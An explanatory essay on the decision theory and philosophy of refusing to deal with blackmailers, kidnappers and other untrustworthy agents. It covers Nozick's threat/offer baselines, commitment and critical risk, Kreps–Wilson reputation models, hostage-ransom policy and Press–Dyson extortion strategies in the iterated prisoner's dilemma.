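# Refusing deals with harmful or untrustworthy agents: the arguments and their basis in decision theory

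## What a concession is, and how a threat differs from an offer

The case for refusing deals with harmful or untrustworthy agents draws on game theory, decision theory and moral philosophy. It concerns bargains with blackmailers, kidnappers, murderous governments and habitual liars, where agreeing looks better than refusing if one considers the bargain by itself, but there may still be good reason to refuse. Some states openly act on such reasons. The United States, for example, has a public policy of never giving in to ransom demands from terrorists. Philosophers and game theorists have defended refusal on several grounds, which are easy to confuse because they can all apply to a single blackmailer.

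In an example from *Blackmail* (Berman, 2011), an acquaintance learns that a husband is cheating on his wife, suspects that she does not know, and threatens to tell her unless the husband pays $10,000. The acquaintance is the threatener, and the husband is the target, the party that must comply or refuse. If he pays, the $10,000 is a concession, meaning something of value (such as money, prisoners, territory or influence) that one party gives another because of what the other threatens or promises.

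The husband may treat the demand as a one-off, or he may follow a policy, a rule that fixes in advance how he responds whenever anyone threatens him this way. He may also precommit, which means acting beforehand to remove one of his later options or make it less attractive. If he moves his savings into an account that needs his wife's signature, he can no longer pay in secret. Policies and precommitments only influence a threatener who believes in them, so credibility matters for refusals as well as threats. Either is credible when others have reason to expect that the person who made it will carry it out.

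Lawyers use the word "blackmail" narrowly. Robinson, Cahill and Bartels point out in *Competing Theories of Blackmail* that the offence is odd because it makes it a crime to threaten to do something legal, such as telling a wife about her husband's affair. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* defines extortion more broadly, as threatening people to get something out of them. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the decision-theoretic discussion, often use "blackmail" to mean any extortion.

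### The game and its numbers

The encounter has three moves. The threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry the threat out. Let one unit be $1,000, so the demand is 10. Suppose that telling the wife would harm the husband by 100 and the acquaintance by 5, since the acquaintance would make an enemy and the police might investigate. If there is no threat, both sides get 0.

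| How the game ends | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target complies | +10 | −10 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat | −5 | −100 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener lets the matter drop | 0 | 0 |

The proportions match an example in the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it.

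In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong sets out the same three moves and gives four conditions that the payoffs must meet for the game to count as extortion. The threatener must prefer the target's surrender to every other outcome, or the threat has no point. The target must find surrender worse than never having been threatened. The threatener must be worse off carrying out the threat than dropping it. The target must be worse off if the threatener carries out the threat than if there had been no threat. The payoffs above meet all four conditions. Armstrong relies on the last one to distinguish extortion from ordinary haggling, in which both sides constantly make threats, but only to walk away.

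Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which starts from the last move. At that move the acquaintance compares −5 with 0 and stays silent. A husband who foresees this expects no harm from refusing, so he refuses. An acquaintance who foresees the refusal gains nothing by making a threat, so he makes none. The reasoning is sound given its assumptions, but blackmailers do get paid, so at least one assumption must often be false.

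Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, argued that a threat has "a certain built-in implausibility" because the last move, carrying it out, usually harms the threatener. He listed four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or either be or appear irrational. If the acquaintance leaves a letter with a lawyer who has irrevocable instructions to post it on Friday unless the money arrives, the acquaintance no longer has a third move. The husband now chooses between −10 and −100, and he pays. In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong's account of a model by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a blackmailer with a credible commitment generally gets the money because of a disclosure it never has to make.

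The target can also commit itself, and the outcome then depends largely on who commits first. Perfect foresight does not necessarily favour the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can simulate each other exactly, and finds two outcomes about equally plausible. In one, the threatener predicts a refusal and never makes the threat. In the other, the target predicts that the threatener will follow through, and gives in.

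Most targets can only guess how likely the threatener is to act. The standard way to handle such a guess is to compare the options' expected utilities, which are found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the husband puts the chance of exposure after a refusal at 30 per cent, refusing is worth 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 0 = −30, so paying 10 is better. If he puts it at 5 per cent, refusing is worth −5 and is the better option. The two options are equally good at 10 per cent, a threshold that Ellsberg called the critical risk.

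### Threats, offers and the baseline

A shopkeeper also names a price that the customer can take or leave. *Factors of extortion scenarios* acknowledges that extortion and bargaining share a payoff structure, since in both the parties settle on a sum that leaves each better off than the worst outcome. Telling them apart requires looking at something outside the proposal.

Most modern work on coercion starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified summary of his account, in which P coerces Q out of doing something when three conditions hold. P aims to stop Q from doing it, P credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it less desirable than not doing it, and Q holds back at least partly to make that consequence less likely. On this account coercion has to succeed, so a husband who refuses to pay has not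 been coerced, even though someone tried to coerce him.

Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on his essay, gives the example of an employer who says the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather keep it open and says this only to influence the vote, he is threatening them. If he would close it whether or not saying so affected the vote, and only wants them to know, he is warning them. It is disputed which he is doing if he really would close the factory but mentions it in the hope of changing their minds. The distinction matters to anyone considering refusal because a reputation for ignoring threats may lead employers to stop making them, but the factory will still close if workers ignore a warning.

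An offer has the same logical form as a threat, in that P will do one thing if and only if Q does another. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a robber and a pharmaceutical company could both say "Your money or your life". Its test is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. A customer who turns down a holiday salesman gets no holiday, which is how things stood before, so she has received an offer. A passer-by who refuses a robber gets hurt, which would not normally have happened, so she has received a threat. Proposals that combine a reward for compliance with a penalty for refusal, which philosophers call "throffers", count as threats because the penalty is the outcome the recipient likes less.

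A threat announces that the target will end up below the baseline if it does not comply, while an offer leaves the other party at the baseline if it declines. The baseline is what would have happened, or what should have happened, if nobody had made a proposal. Most of the trouble with these definitions has come from the ambiguity between "would" and "should". Nozick spoke of the normal or expected course of events, and expecting something can mean predicting it or having a right to it.

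The two lead to different results in his own best-known example. Kiener's *Coercion* quotes it from the essay: a slave owner usually beats his slave every morning for no reason, and today he promises to skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if judged by what the slave can predict, since refusing leaves him no worse off than usual. It is a threat if judged by what morality requires, since nobody should be beating him at all. Most readers feel sure that the slave acts under a threat.

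But the moral baseline does not always determine whether a proposal is a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* sets another of Nozick's cases beside the first. A drug supplier who normally sells an addict his dose for $20 now demands that the addict also do a disagreeable job. If morality requires the supplier to sell no drugs, Nozick's verdict that the new terms are a threat makes sense only if the baseline is the usual $20 sale. Nozick reconciled the two verdicts by letting the recipient's preference decide whenever the baselines differ. The slave prefers the moral baseline, in which he is not beaten, while the addict prefers the usual one, in which he can buy his dose for $20.

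Several philosophers have found this too convenient. Michael Gorr asked why preference should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed that it should decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that customers would also prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who do not pay their bills is coercing them. Harry Frankfurt criticized the appeal to normality itself. His example, as a second handout, *Coercion* (2026), reports, was a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion the Stanford Encyclopedia treats as the current standard, used the moral baseline alone. He held that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, typically because his rights would be violated, and that it coerces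 only if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Perhaps no single baseline is right for every purpose. Whether refusal will discourage further demands depends on what the proposer would do with no hope of a concession, so judging that requires the predictive baseline. The moral baseline is needed to judge whether the proposer wrongs the recipient. The slave owner's proposal is a grave wrong, but a slave who refuses it can expect the usual beating, and he gains nothing by refusing unless the owner beats him partly to have something to trade.

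Berman's example of the husband raises the opposite problem. Berman thinks it plausible that the acquaintance would be morally permitted to tell the wife. If so, the husband has no right to avoid the disclosure, and the proposal is not a threat by the moral baseline. People may ordinarily threaten to do what they are permitted to do, which Berman calls bargaining, but not what they are forbidden to do, which he calls extortion. Blackmail is an exception because the threat is wrong even if the disclosure would be permissible, and Berman presents this as a puzzle that any theory of blackmail has to solve. By the predictive baseline, the proposal is a threat if the acquaintance would otherwise have kept quiet. If his conscience would have led him to tell the wife anyway, he is selling his silence, and the proposal is an offer.

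### Hard cases

A child is drowning, and a man on the bank tells the parent that he will go in for $1,000. Without him the child would drown, so by one reckoning he is selling a service and the parent should be glad he turned up. Nozick discussed a similar case, and the handout on his essay concludes that the man is making a threat where rescue is routine and an offer where people commonly let strangers drown. Few people will accept that local custom decides which it is. On the moral baseline, he owes the child a rescue and is charging for what he already owes. Either way, the parent should pay and complain afterwards, because the child will die if the parent refuses, and the chance of meeting another such rescuer is small.

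Plea bargains are harder to classify. Suppose a prosecutor tells a defendant that he can plead guilty to a lesser charge and serve two years, or stand trial on a charge that carries ten. If the prosecutor would have brought the ten-year charge anyway, the proposal is an offer by the predictive baseline. If she added the charge only to have something to drop, refusing leaves the defendant worse off than he would have been without plea bargaining, so the proposal is a threat. The defendant cannot tell the two prosecutors apart. If he were known never to plead guilty, the second would have no reason to inflate the charges, but the first would still take him to trial. By the moral baseline, the classification depends on whether the evidence and the law warrant the charge, and an innocent defendant can say that he should not be facing either sentence.

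Suppose a merchant sells grain at a ruinous price in a famine. A family that declines is no hungrier than before he arrived, so he has made them an offer, unless one holds that he ought to give food away to people that poor. On David Zimmerman's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, whether a proposal is coercive depends on whether the proposer is keeping the recipient from something better. His example is a destitute worker on an island whose only employer pays a pittance. If the employer also prevents the worker from building a boat, the proposal is coercive; otherwise it may be exploitative, but it isn't coercive. By the same reasoning, the merchant coerces his customers if he has closed the road to other sellers, but not if he merely arrived first. Joan McGregor rejects this appeal to causes. She considers a proposal coercive if the weaker party depends on the stronger,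 and the stronger can affect whether some great evil befalls the weaker and takes advantage of this. Whichever account is right, a family with a policy of never buying grain from profiteers would starve long before the policy changed the market.

### Attempts at a sharper definition

Decision theorists want a definition that an agent could use to tell threats from offers without already knowing which is which, and contributors to LessWrong have tried to supply one. Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010) starts with something close to the predictive baseline. It defines blackmail as a case where another agent's decision presents you with two options, both worse for you than the default and one of them better for the blackmailer. In trade, the options are better for you than the default.

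He then criticized his own definition. By the time you are deciding whether to pay, the default is no longer available, so it is unclear why it should affect the choice. But without a default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, and every neighbour is giving you the "charitable gift of not blowing up your car". Nesov suspected that people call a situation blackmail when part of their mind has already worked out that they should not cooperate. If so, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" says little, because it does not explain how to tell which situations are blackmail, which is the hard part.

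One commenter proposed redefining the default as what the other party would have done if it had not thought of you as someone who responds to incentives. Under this definition, a demand for $1,000 from a decent person on the riverbank is blackmail, because he would have saved the child without being paid. The same demand from an imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips is trade, because the AI would have let the child drown. The proposal keeps what seems right about the predictive baseline without relying on custom. Another reader objected that the idea of "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not well defined.

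The commenter also noticed a way to exploit the test. Suppose an agent makes itself cruel, so that it now enjoys hurting you. In the game above, it might now gain 5 by carrying out the threat instead of losing 5. It would have hurt you anyway, so the test counts its proposal to stop for a payment of 10 as an offer. The commenter's answer was to apply the test one step earlier. The agent would not have made itself cruel unless it expected you to respond to incentives, so the whole manoeuvre is a threat. That seems right, but it requires the target to know the agent's history. An agent that was born cruel makes the same proposal as one that became cruel for profit, but only the second could have been deterred from becoming cruel by foreseeing a refusal.

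Other commenters distinguished threats from trades by whether the target is glad to have been approached. A person offered a trade is glad, but a person facing a threat would prefer that the threatener had picked someone else. This test fits most of the clear cases, and it explains why someone would want a reputation for refusing threats and accepting trades. It still relies on a comparison with what would have happened if the proposer had gone elsewhere.

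Armstrong acknowledges that his payoff conditions have the same dependence. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union's was that countries could station missiles with their allies, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each could sincerely see the other as the extortionist. Similarly, a photographer who happens to catch an adulterous couple in the background of a picture and sells it to them might be charging a fair fee for suppressing it. The case is less clear if he spends his days where such couples meet, or if photographers can make a living only by working in those places.

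In *Semi open thread blackmail*, Armstrong added the example of a contract that doesn't mention a car's colour. The seller has agreed to build the car for £100, and black paint would cost him £1 and green paint £150. The buyer much prefers black and took it as the default, but never thought to specify it. If the seller now demands extra money not to paint the car green, he breaks no term of the contract, but his demand has every feature of a threat, including that carrying it out would cost him money.

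*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests defining the default as what each party would do if it were only pursuing its own interests. It also gives a counterexample, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. An egoist would walk past by default, so the law technically extorts help from him, but hardly anyone objects because the average person gains from living under such a law. None of these definitions can be applied using the payoffs alone, because each depends on a counterfactual that the two sides may describe differently. Armstrong concludes that settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know what it is.

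### Four reasons to refuse

Berman's husband could refuse for any of four reasons, and "never deal with blackmailers" may express all of them at once.

The most familiar argument concerns incentives. If he pays, the acquaintance learns that the threat was worth making, and so does anyone else who hears of it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* offers this as a possible explanation of the common intuition against giving in, and adds that the true cost of meeting a $10,000 demand may be much more than $10,000 if it invites further threats. The argument applies to people who threaten because they expect a concession, but not to an acquaintance who was going to tell the wife anyway. With an honest trader, it favors making the deal, since a successful sale encourages more people to offer things one wants.

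He might also doubt that he will get what he pays for, since the acquaintance will still know the secret after being paid. Thomas Hobbes described the general problem in 1651, writing that without some power to enforce agreements, "he that performs first has no assurance the other will perform after". This objection applies to any unreliable partner, including a swindler who makes a generous offer and threatens nobody. It does not apply to a blackmailer known for keeping his word, but the argument from incentives applies to him with full force, because victims are more willing to pay a blackmailer they can rely on. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) combines the two objections in one account, on which the blackmailer's proposal is coercive and the resulting agreement is fraudulent, but either objection can hold without the other.

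Suppose instead that the acquaintance keeps every promise and wants small favours at the husband's office rather than cash. After a year of doing these favours and lying to cover them up, the husband may have become someone who does such things without much thought. The argument from corruption concerns partners whose terms or company change the judgement and character of the person who deals with them. Such a partner may be honest and may have made only offers.

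Or the acquaintance might want false testimony against an innocent man. The husband would then have reason to refuse because what he would be agreeing to is wrong, even if he were guaranteed silence, promised that no one else would ever learn of the deal, and fully confident in his own character. The same objection applies to any partner whose demands or projects would make the other side a party to serious injustice. The philosopher Avishai Margalit calls the political form of such a deal a rotten compromise, meaning an agreement that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime of cruelty and humiliation.

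## Why a policy of refusing can stop threats from being made

If a husband were certain to refuse every blackmailer, and blackmailers knew this, nobody out for money would have a reason to blackmail him. That is the incentive argument for refusal in its simplest form. It explains how refusing can make sense for someone who would lose ten times as much from exposure as from paying. He suffers the larger loss only if somebody tests him, and a policy of refusing gives people a reason not to. The argument has four premises:

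1. The threatener makes threats only for what it expects to gain by them.
2. It can foresee, at least roughly, how the target will respond.
3. Carrying out the threat would cost it something.
4. The target's refusal is credible, even though paying would be cheaper once the threat has arrived.

If all four are true, someone who threatens a refuser can only back down with nothing or carry out the threat at a loss, and a threatener who foresees this will leave the target alone. But any of the four can be false. Someone who wants revenge isn't threatening for gain. A swindler who sends one demand to a million addresses knows nothing about any particular recipient. Some threateners enjoy carrying out their threats, and many people who vow never to pay would pay if they were threatened.

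### How firm a refusal has to be

The husband's critical risk, the chance of exposure above which he should pay, is 10 per cent. Critical risk equals the size of the demand divided by the size of the threatened harm, here 10/100.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the same idea to nuclear war. He defined the Soviet critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. He wanted the United States to raise it so that an ambiguous warning would not make a first strike look sensible. He thought the main way to do this was to replace vulnerable weapons with less vulnerable ones such as submarines. A target of blackmail can raise its critical risk by reducing the threatened harm. If the husband confesses to part of the affair, and this reduces the harm from full exposure to 20,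 he should refuse unless he thinks exposure is more likely than not.

Bank tellers have a very low critical risk. Tim Harford's column in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) describes a woman who walked into a bank in December 1958, put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and handed over a note threatening to throw acid. Throwing it would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence, yet the teller filled her bag. The money was not his, so he lost almost nothing by complying, and even a tiny chance of acid in the face was enough reason to do so. When the police caught her at a second robbery, the glass held tap water. Banks began to install locks and alarms that their staff could not override.

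The threatener has a threshold too. Suppose the acquaintance has already left his letter with the lawyer, so that he gains 10 from payment and loses 5 from a refusal. If c is the probability of payment, his threat is worth 10c − 5(1 − c), which is positive only if c is greater than 5/(5 + 10), or one third. The husband therefore doesn't have to be perfectly resolute. If blackmailers think he is 70 per cent likely to refuse, they lose by threatening him. The threshold depends heavily on what it costs to carry out the threat:

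| Effect on the threatener of carrying out the threat | Chance of payment above which a demand for 10 is profitable |
|---|---|
| Costs 50 | 83% |
| Costs 5 | 33% |
| Costs 1 | 9% |
| Costs nothing | 0% |
| Brings a gain of 5 | Profitable even if payment is impossible |

If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, any chance of payment makes the threat worth making. Only certain refusal removes the gain, and even then the threatener is indifferent between making the threat and not making it. If the threatener gains 5 by carrying out the threat, refusal cannot deter it, because the threatener gains whether or not the target pays.

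A threatener that has not bound itself also loses nothing when the target refuses, because it can let the matter drop. This kind of bluff is limited by the risk of making a threat at all. In the InvestSMART column, Harford passes on the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's observation that a blackmail victim who is not himself a criminal can go to the police, and that the blackmailer then cannot reveal the secret without risking a longer sentence. If the danger of arrest is equivalent to a loss of 1, bluffing the husband is profitable only if he is more than 10 per cent likely to pay.

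*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on the same site as *Factors of extortion scenarios*, proposes that extortion works well only under three conditions. The threatener must stand to gain more than it could lose. The target's loss from paying must be smaller than the additional loss it would suffer if it refused and the threatener followed through. The threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. The husband's game meets all three, with ratios of 10 to 5, 10 to 90 and 100 to 5. The first two conditions are rough versions of the two thresholds. The third is harder to defend, and the essay concedes that it finds no fundamental obstacle to threats that fail to meet it. Schelling (1956) had already given a counterexample in *An Essay on Bargaining*, in which a driver threatens to smash another driver's old car with their own new one. The threat may succeed if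 the other driver believes it.

Both thresholds change if the target can retaliate. Alice could destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost to herself of $500, so her threat was worth making only if she thought he was more than a third likely to pay her $1,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and the threat is profitable only if he is more than 71 per cent likely to give in. But Bob's critical risk falls slightly, from 10 to 9 per cent, because he would lose $11,000 if both buttons were pressed. The counterthreat therefore makes him a less attractive target, but also slightly more willing to give in if somebody threatens him anyway.

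All these probabilities are guesses that each side makes about the other. Ellsberg stressed in his lecture on blackmail that payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. He concluded that successful blackmail is an art, and resisting it presumably is too.

### Binding oneself and being out of reach

Once a threatener has committed to carrying out its threat if it isn't paid, the husband is better off paying, and both of them know it. He needs a way to make his refusal believable before the threatener commits.

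Schelling's general answer was that the easiest way to persuade someone that something is true is to make it true. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gains by making his own alternatives worse. The husband could do the same by signing an agreement to forfeit a large sum to a friend if he ever pays a blackmailer. Any forfeit above 90 would be enough, since paying would then be worse for him than exposure.

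Schelling also saw how to get around such a contract. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if it refuses, in which case the third party collects nothing. A blackmailer could make the husband's friend a similar proposal. The commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach or values its reputation for never renegotiating more than any single bargain.

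Removing the target's power to comply is often simpler. Schelling's examples include bank vaults with time locks and trucks with signs stating that the driver can't control the alarm or lock. At Yale, where he taught, instructors couldn't change a grade once they had recorded it, so an angry student had nothing to gain by threatening them. Negotiators can protect themselves by having a narrow brief. If two countries are bargaining over tariffs on cheese and cars, one might threaten a punitive tariff on something else, but the threat is useless against representatives whose instructions allow them to discuss only cheese and cars.

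Threats also have to reach the target. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a shopkeeper he can never find, and a kidnapper gets no ransom if he cannot contact the family. Schelling suggested a "perhaps impractical" law requiring that all of a kidnap victim's interested friends and relatives be confined immediately. More realistically, rotating watchmen or assigning them in random pairs makes it harder for criminals to bribe or threaten them.

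All of these measures must be in place before the threatener commits itself. Going into hiding after the acquaintance has instructed the lawyer only guarantees that the letter will be sent. Schelling described a similar danger when two people bargain by post and each is bound by signing a letter. Their letters may cross, leaving them bound to incompatible demands. A target runs the same risk if it binds itself to refuse without the threatener's knowledge, or at the same moment as the threatener commits itself.

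Threateners can sometimes become credible without any preparation. Schelling remarked that a threatener might pretend to want revenge badly enough to accept harm to itself, but that this is easiest for people who really are vengeful. *Credible Threats* (2025) takes up this idea, using anger and frustration to explain why people carry out threats when doing so does not benefit them. Its theory draws on the psychological hypothesis that people grow more frustrated when something blocks their goals and lowers what they can expect to receive. If that is right, a refusal can itself make the threatener willing to punish. A target who makes its policy clear from the start might then provoke less anger than one who seems likely to give in and refuses at the last moment. However, an angry threatener does not fit well with the premise that threateners act for gain.

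### When threats keep coming

Perhaps the most common way to make a refusal credible is to stake one's reputation on it. Schelling observed that bargainers have an advantage if they can point to many other negotiations that a concession would damage. This works only if other people can see the demand and its outcome, so a threatener may offer to keep a payment secret. With the husband's payoffs, refusing once leaves him 90 worse off than paying, and each later threat that the refusal prevents leaves him 10 better off. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than nine later threats.

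Game theorists found this hard to justify, though it sounds like common sense. The economist Reinhard Selten posed the problem in *The chain store paradox* (1978), with a story about a store that has branches in, say, twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the store keeps its monopoly there. If the rival enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Within that one town, sharing is the better choice for the store. Yet it seems obvious that the store should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

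But in the twentieth town no later rivals are left to scare, so the store will share the market, and the rival, knowing this, will enter. Fighting in the nineteenth town could only be useful if it influenced the twentieth, where the outcome is already settled, so the store shares again. The same reasoning applies to every town back to the first, so every rival enters and the store never fights. The argument carries over to blackmail, with blackmailers in place of rivals, a binding threat in place of entry, and refusing and taking the punishment in place of a price war. A target facing a known number of threats therefore gives in to every one. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, the working paper behind the published article, called the gap between this reasoning and plausible behaviour disturbing, and suggested that explaining how people behave would take a theory of limited rationality.

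Two papers published side by side in 1982 showed how to restore the common-sense result while keeping the players rational. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the paradox to the assumption that everyone knows giving in is the store's best response, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under that assumption, even a rival who has watched the store fight nineteen times remains certain that it will not fight a twentieth. If rivals have even a slight doubt about what kind of opponent they face, the store's past behaviour becomes evidence of what it will do next, which gives the store a reason to build a record of fighting.

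Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out what happens when there is a small chance that the store is a "strong" type that prefers fighting. Their numerical example can be retold as a series of threats. Each threatener gains as much from a payment as it loses from a refusal, so it threatens only if it thinks payment is more than 50 per cent likely. An ordinary target would rather pay than refuse in any single encounter, but threateners think there is a 10 per cent chance that this target is stubborn and would rather refuse.

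While five or more threateners remain, even an ordinary target would refuse a threat, because a single payment would prove that it was not stubborn and every later threatener would then threaten it. Threateners foresee this and keep away. The fourth from last also keeps away, although by then an ordinary target might pay. With three left, so few threats lie ahead that an ordinary target would refuse only one time in three. The threatener puts the overall chance of refusal at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 40 per cent, and makes its threat. If the target pays, it loses its reputation for stubbornness. If it refuses, the next threatener divides the 10 per cent chance of a stubborn refusal by the 40 per cent chance of any refusal and concludes that the target is 25 per cent likely to be stubborn. At that probability, the next threatener is exactly indifferent between making a threat and staying away.

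Even if threateners initially think there is only one chance in a thousand that the target is stubborn, they stay away as long as more than ten of them remain. Milgrom and Roberts found much the same pattern when they assumed that the store might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. They also found that as the rivals' doubts shrink towards zero, the chance of any fight happening shrinks too, but the chance that a fight would deter later rivals does not. A reputation for refusing might therefore deter threats even when refusals are very rare, which would make its effect difficult to detect in the historical record.

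Whether the target gains from refusing depends partly on how many threats he expects and how much he cares about the later ones. The simplest version of Kreps and Wilson's solution assumes that being left alone saves the target more than one refusal costs him. The husband, however, saves only 10 each time he is left alone and loses 90 each time he refuses. Kreps and Wilson report that the same basic pattern appears in such cases if enough threats remain, but that the last rounds are more complicated. Even if the threats would otherwise continue for ever, the husband gains from refusing only if he values avoiding the next threat more than 90 per cent as much as avoiding one now.

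Threateners can have reputations too. Kreps and Wilson also studied a store that faces the same rival repeatedly, with each side unsure how tough the other is. This leads to a war of attrition. In each round both sides probably hold out and accept a loss, hoping the other is about to give up, until one does or both turn out to be truly tough. Rivals who each face the store only once have no reputation to protect and little reason to keep fighting. A policy of refusing should therefore work best for a lasting institution that deals with one-off threateners, and worst for a shopkeeper threatened by a neighbourhood gang that has its own reputation to protect.

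Kreps and Wilson acknowledged another limitation. They suspected that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of a long game by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they noted that game theory provides no basis for that choice. Their model shows that building a reputation for refusal can be rational, but finding out whether actual kidnappers or blackmailers reason this way requires evidence about them.

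### A vow never to negotiate

Governments that promise never to bargain with hostage-takers rely on this kind of reputation. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game to study when a government would want to bind itself in this way, together with how much it would choose to spend on making attacks fail.

The better a government's security, the less certain its refusal to pay has to be to deter kidnappers. Suppose kidnappers who take a hostage gain 10 if the government pays and lose 5 if it refuses. If every attempt succeeds in taking a hostage, kidnapping is profitable only if the chance of payment is above one third. Suppose better security then makes half of all attempts fail, and that kidnappers also lose 5 when an attempt fails. An attempt is now worth 7.5c − 5 on average, where c is the chance that the government pays once they have a hostage, so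 it is profitable only if c is above two thirds. The government can therefore deter kidnappers even if they think it will probably pay, whereas without the better security it would have to convince them that the chance of payment was below one third.

A government's vow to refuse concessions can deter every kidnapping only under demanding conditions. Kidnappers must believe the vow. They must not want anything they could get without a concession, such as publicity or the death of an enemy. And the government must never care so much about a hostage that it would rather break its word, which is probably the hardest condition to meet.

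Suppose a ransom costs the government 10, and breaking its vow not to pay would do damage to its credibility equivalent to losing another 60. The government will refuse to pay for a hostage whose life it values at 50 but pay for one whose life it values at 100, because losing 70 is better than losing 100. If kidnappers seize people at random, and the government values only one hostage in ten at more than 70, they can expect payment one time in ten and are better off not kidnapping anyone. But kidnappers often choose whom to seize. If they can capture a minister's daughter or a bus full of schoolchildren, they can expect to be paid, so the vow fails to protect the people the government values most.

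The government could raise the penalty for breaking its word until it would never pay for anyone. It would then lose the hostage it valued at 100 if kidnappers took one anyway, either because they doubted the vow or for reasons unrelated to ransom. If it expects to give in eventually, it may do better not to make the vow, since breaking it adds a loss of 60 to every ransom. So even a government convinced by the incentive argument can have a reason not to bind itself.

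### Extortion without a spoken threat

Extortion can also happen without an announced demand. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can extort another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties. In each round, two players independently choose to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

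Press and Dyson discovered strategies that fix the relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) gives the general definition. Call the extortioner's average payoff x, its partner's y, and the payoff for mutual defection P. An extortion strategy guarantees that

x − P = χ(y − P), where χ is greater than 1.

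The extortioner's surplus, the amount by which its average payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1, is always χ times its partner's. One such strategy, with χ = 3, defects in the first round and whenever its partner defected in the previous round. If both cooperated in the previous round, it cooperates 69 per cent of the time. If it defected while its partner cooperated, it cooperates 54 per cent of the time. Against a partner who always cooperates, it cooperates in about 64 per cent of rounds. The extortioner then averages 3.73 and the partner 1.91, so their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. If the partner always defects, both average 1.

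A partner who wants only to maximize its own payoff should always cooperate. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that this gives the extortioner more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson's result is different for a partner who understands what is happening. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains that the game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. The partner can accept its poor share or hold out, which lowers both payoffs. Holding out completely lowers the partner's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so the partner has some leverage if the extortioner responds to incentives.

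In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond. Sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds for money against a computer program, without being told what their opponent was. Half faced an extortion strategy, the stronger version of which was the one just described. The other half faced "generous" strategies, which also rewarded cooperation but never earned more than the student. In all four versions of the game, students would have earned most by cooperating in every round.

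The students cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds against the extortion programs, compared with 67.7 per cent against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generosity. The extortion programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs, which earned about 24 cents a round compared with 19 and 21 for the extortion programs. Against the stronger extortion program, a student who cooperated 10 per cent less lost 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

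The students may not have worked out that cooperating would earn them more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result and suggests that the earlier subjects had too little opportunity to learn. Hilbe and colleagues had doubted this explanation, because students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered comparable rewards. More than half of the participants also said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions. Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, the experiment shows that resistance made extortion less profitable, but it could not show that resistance stops extortion, because the programs were unable to change their strategy.

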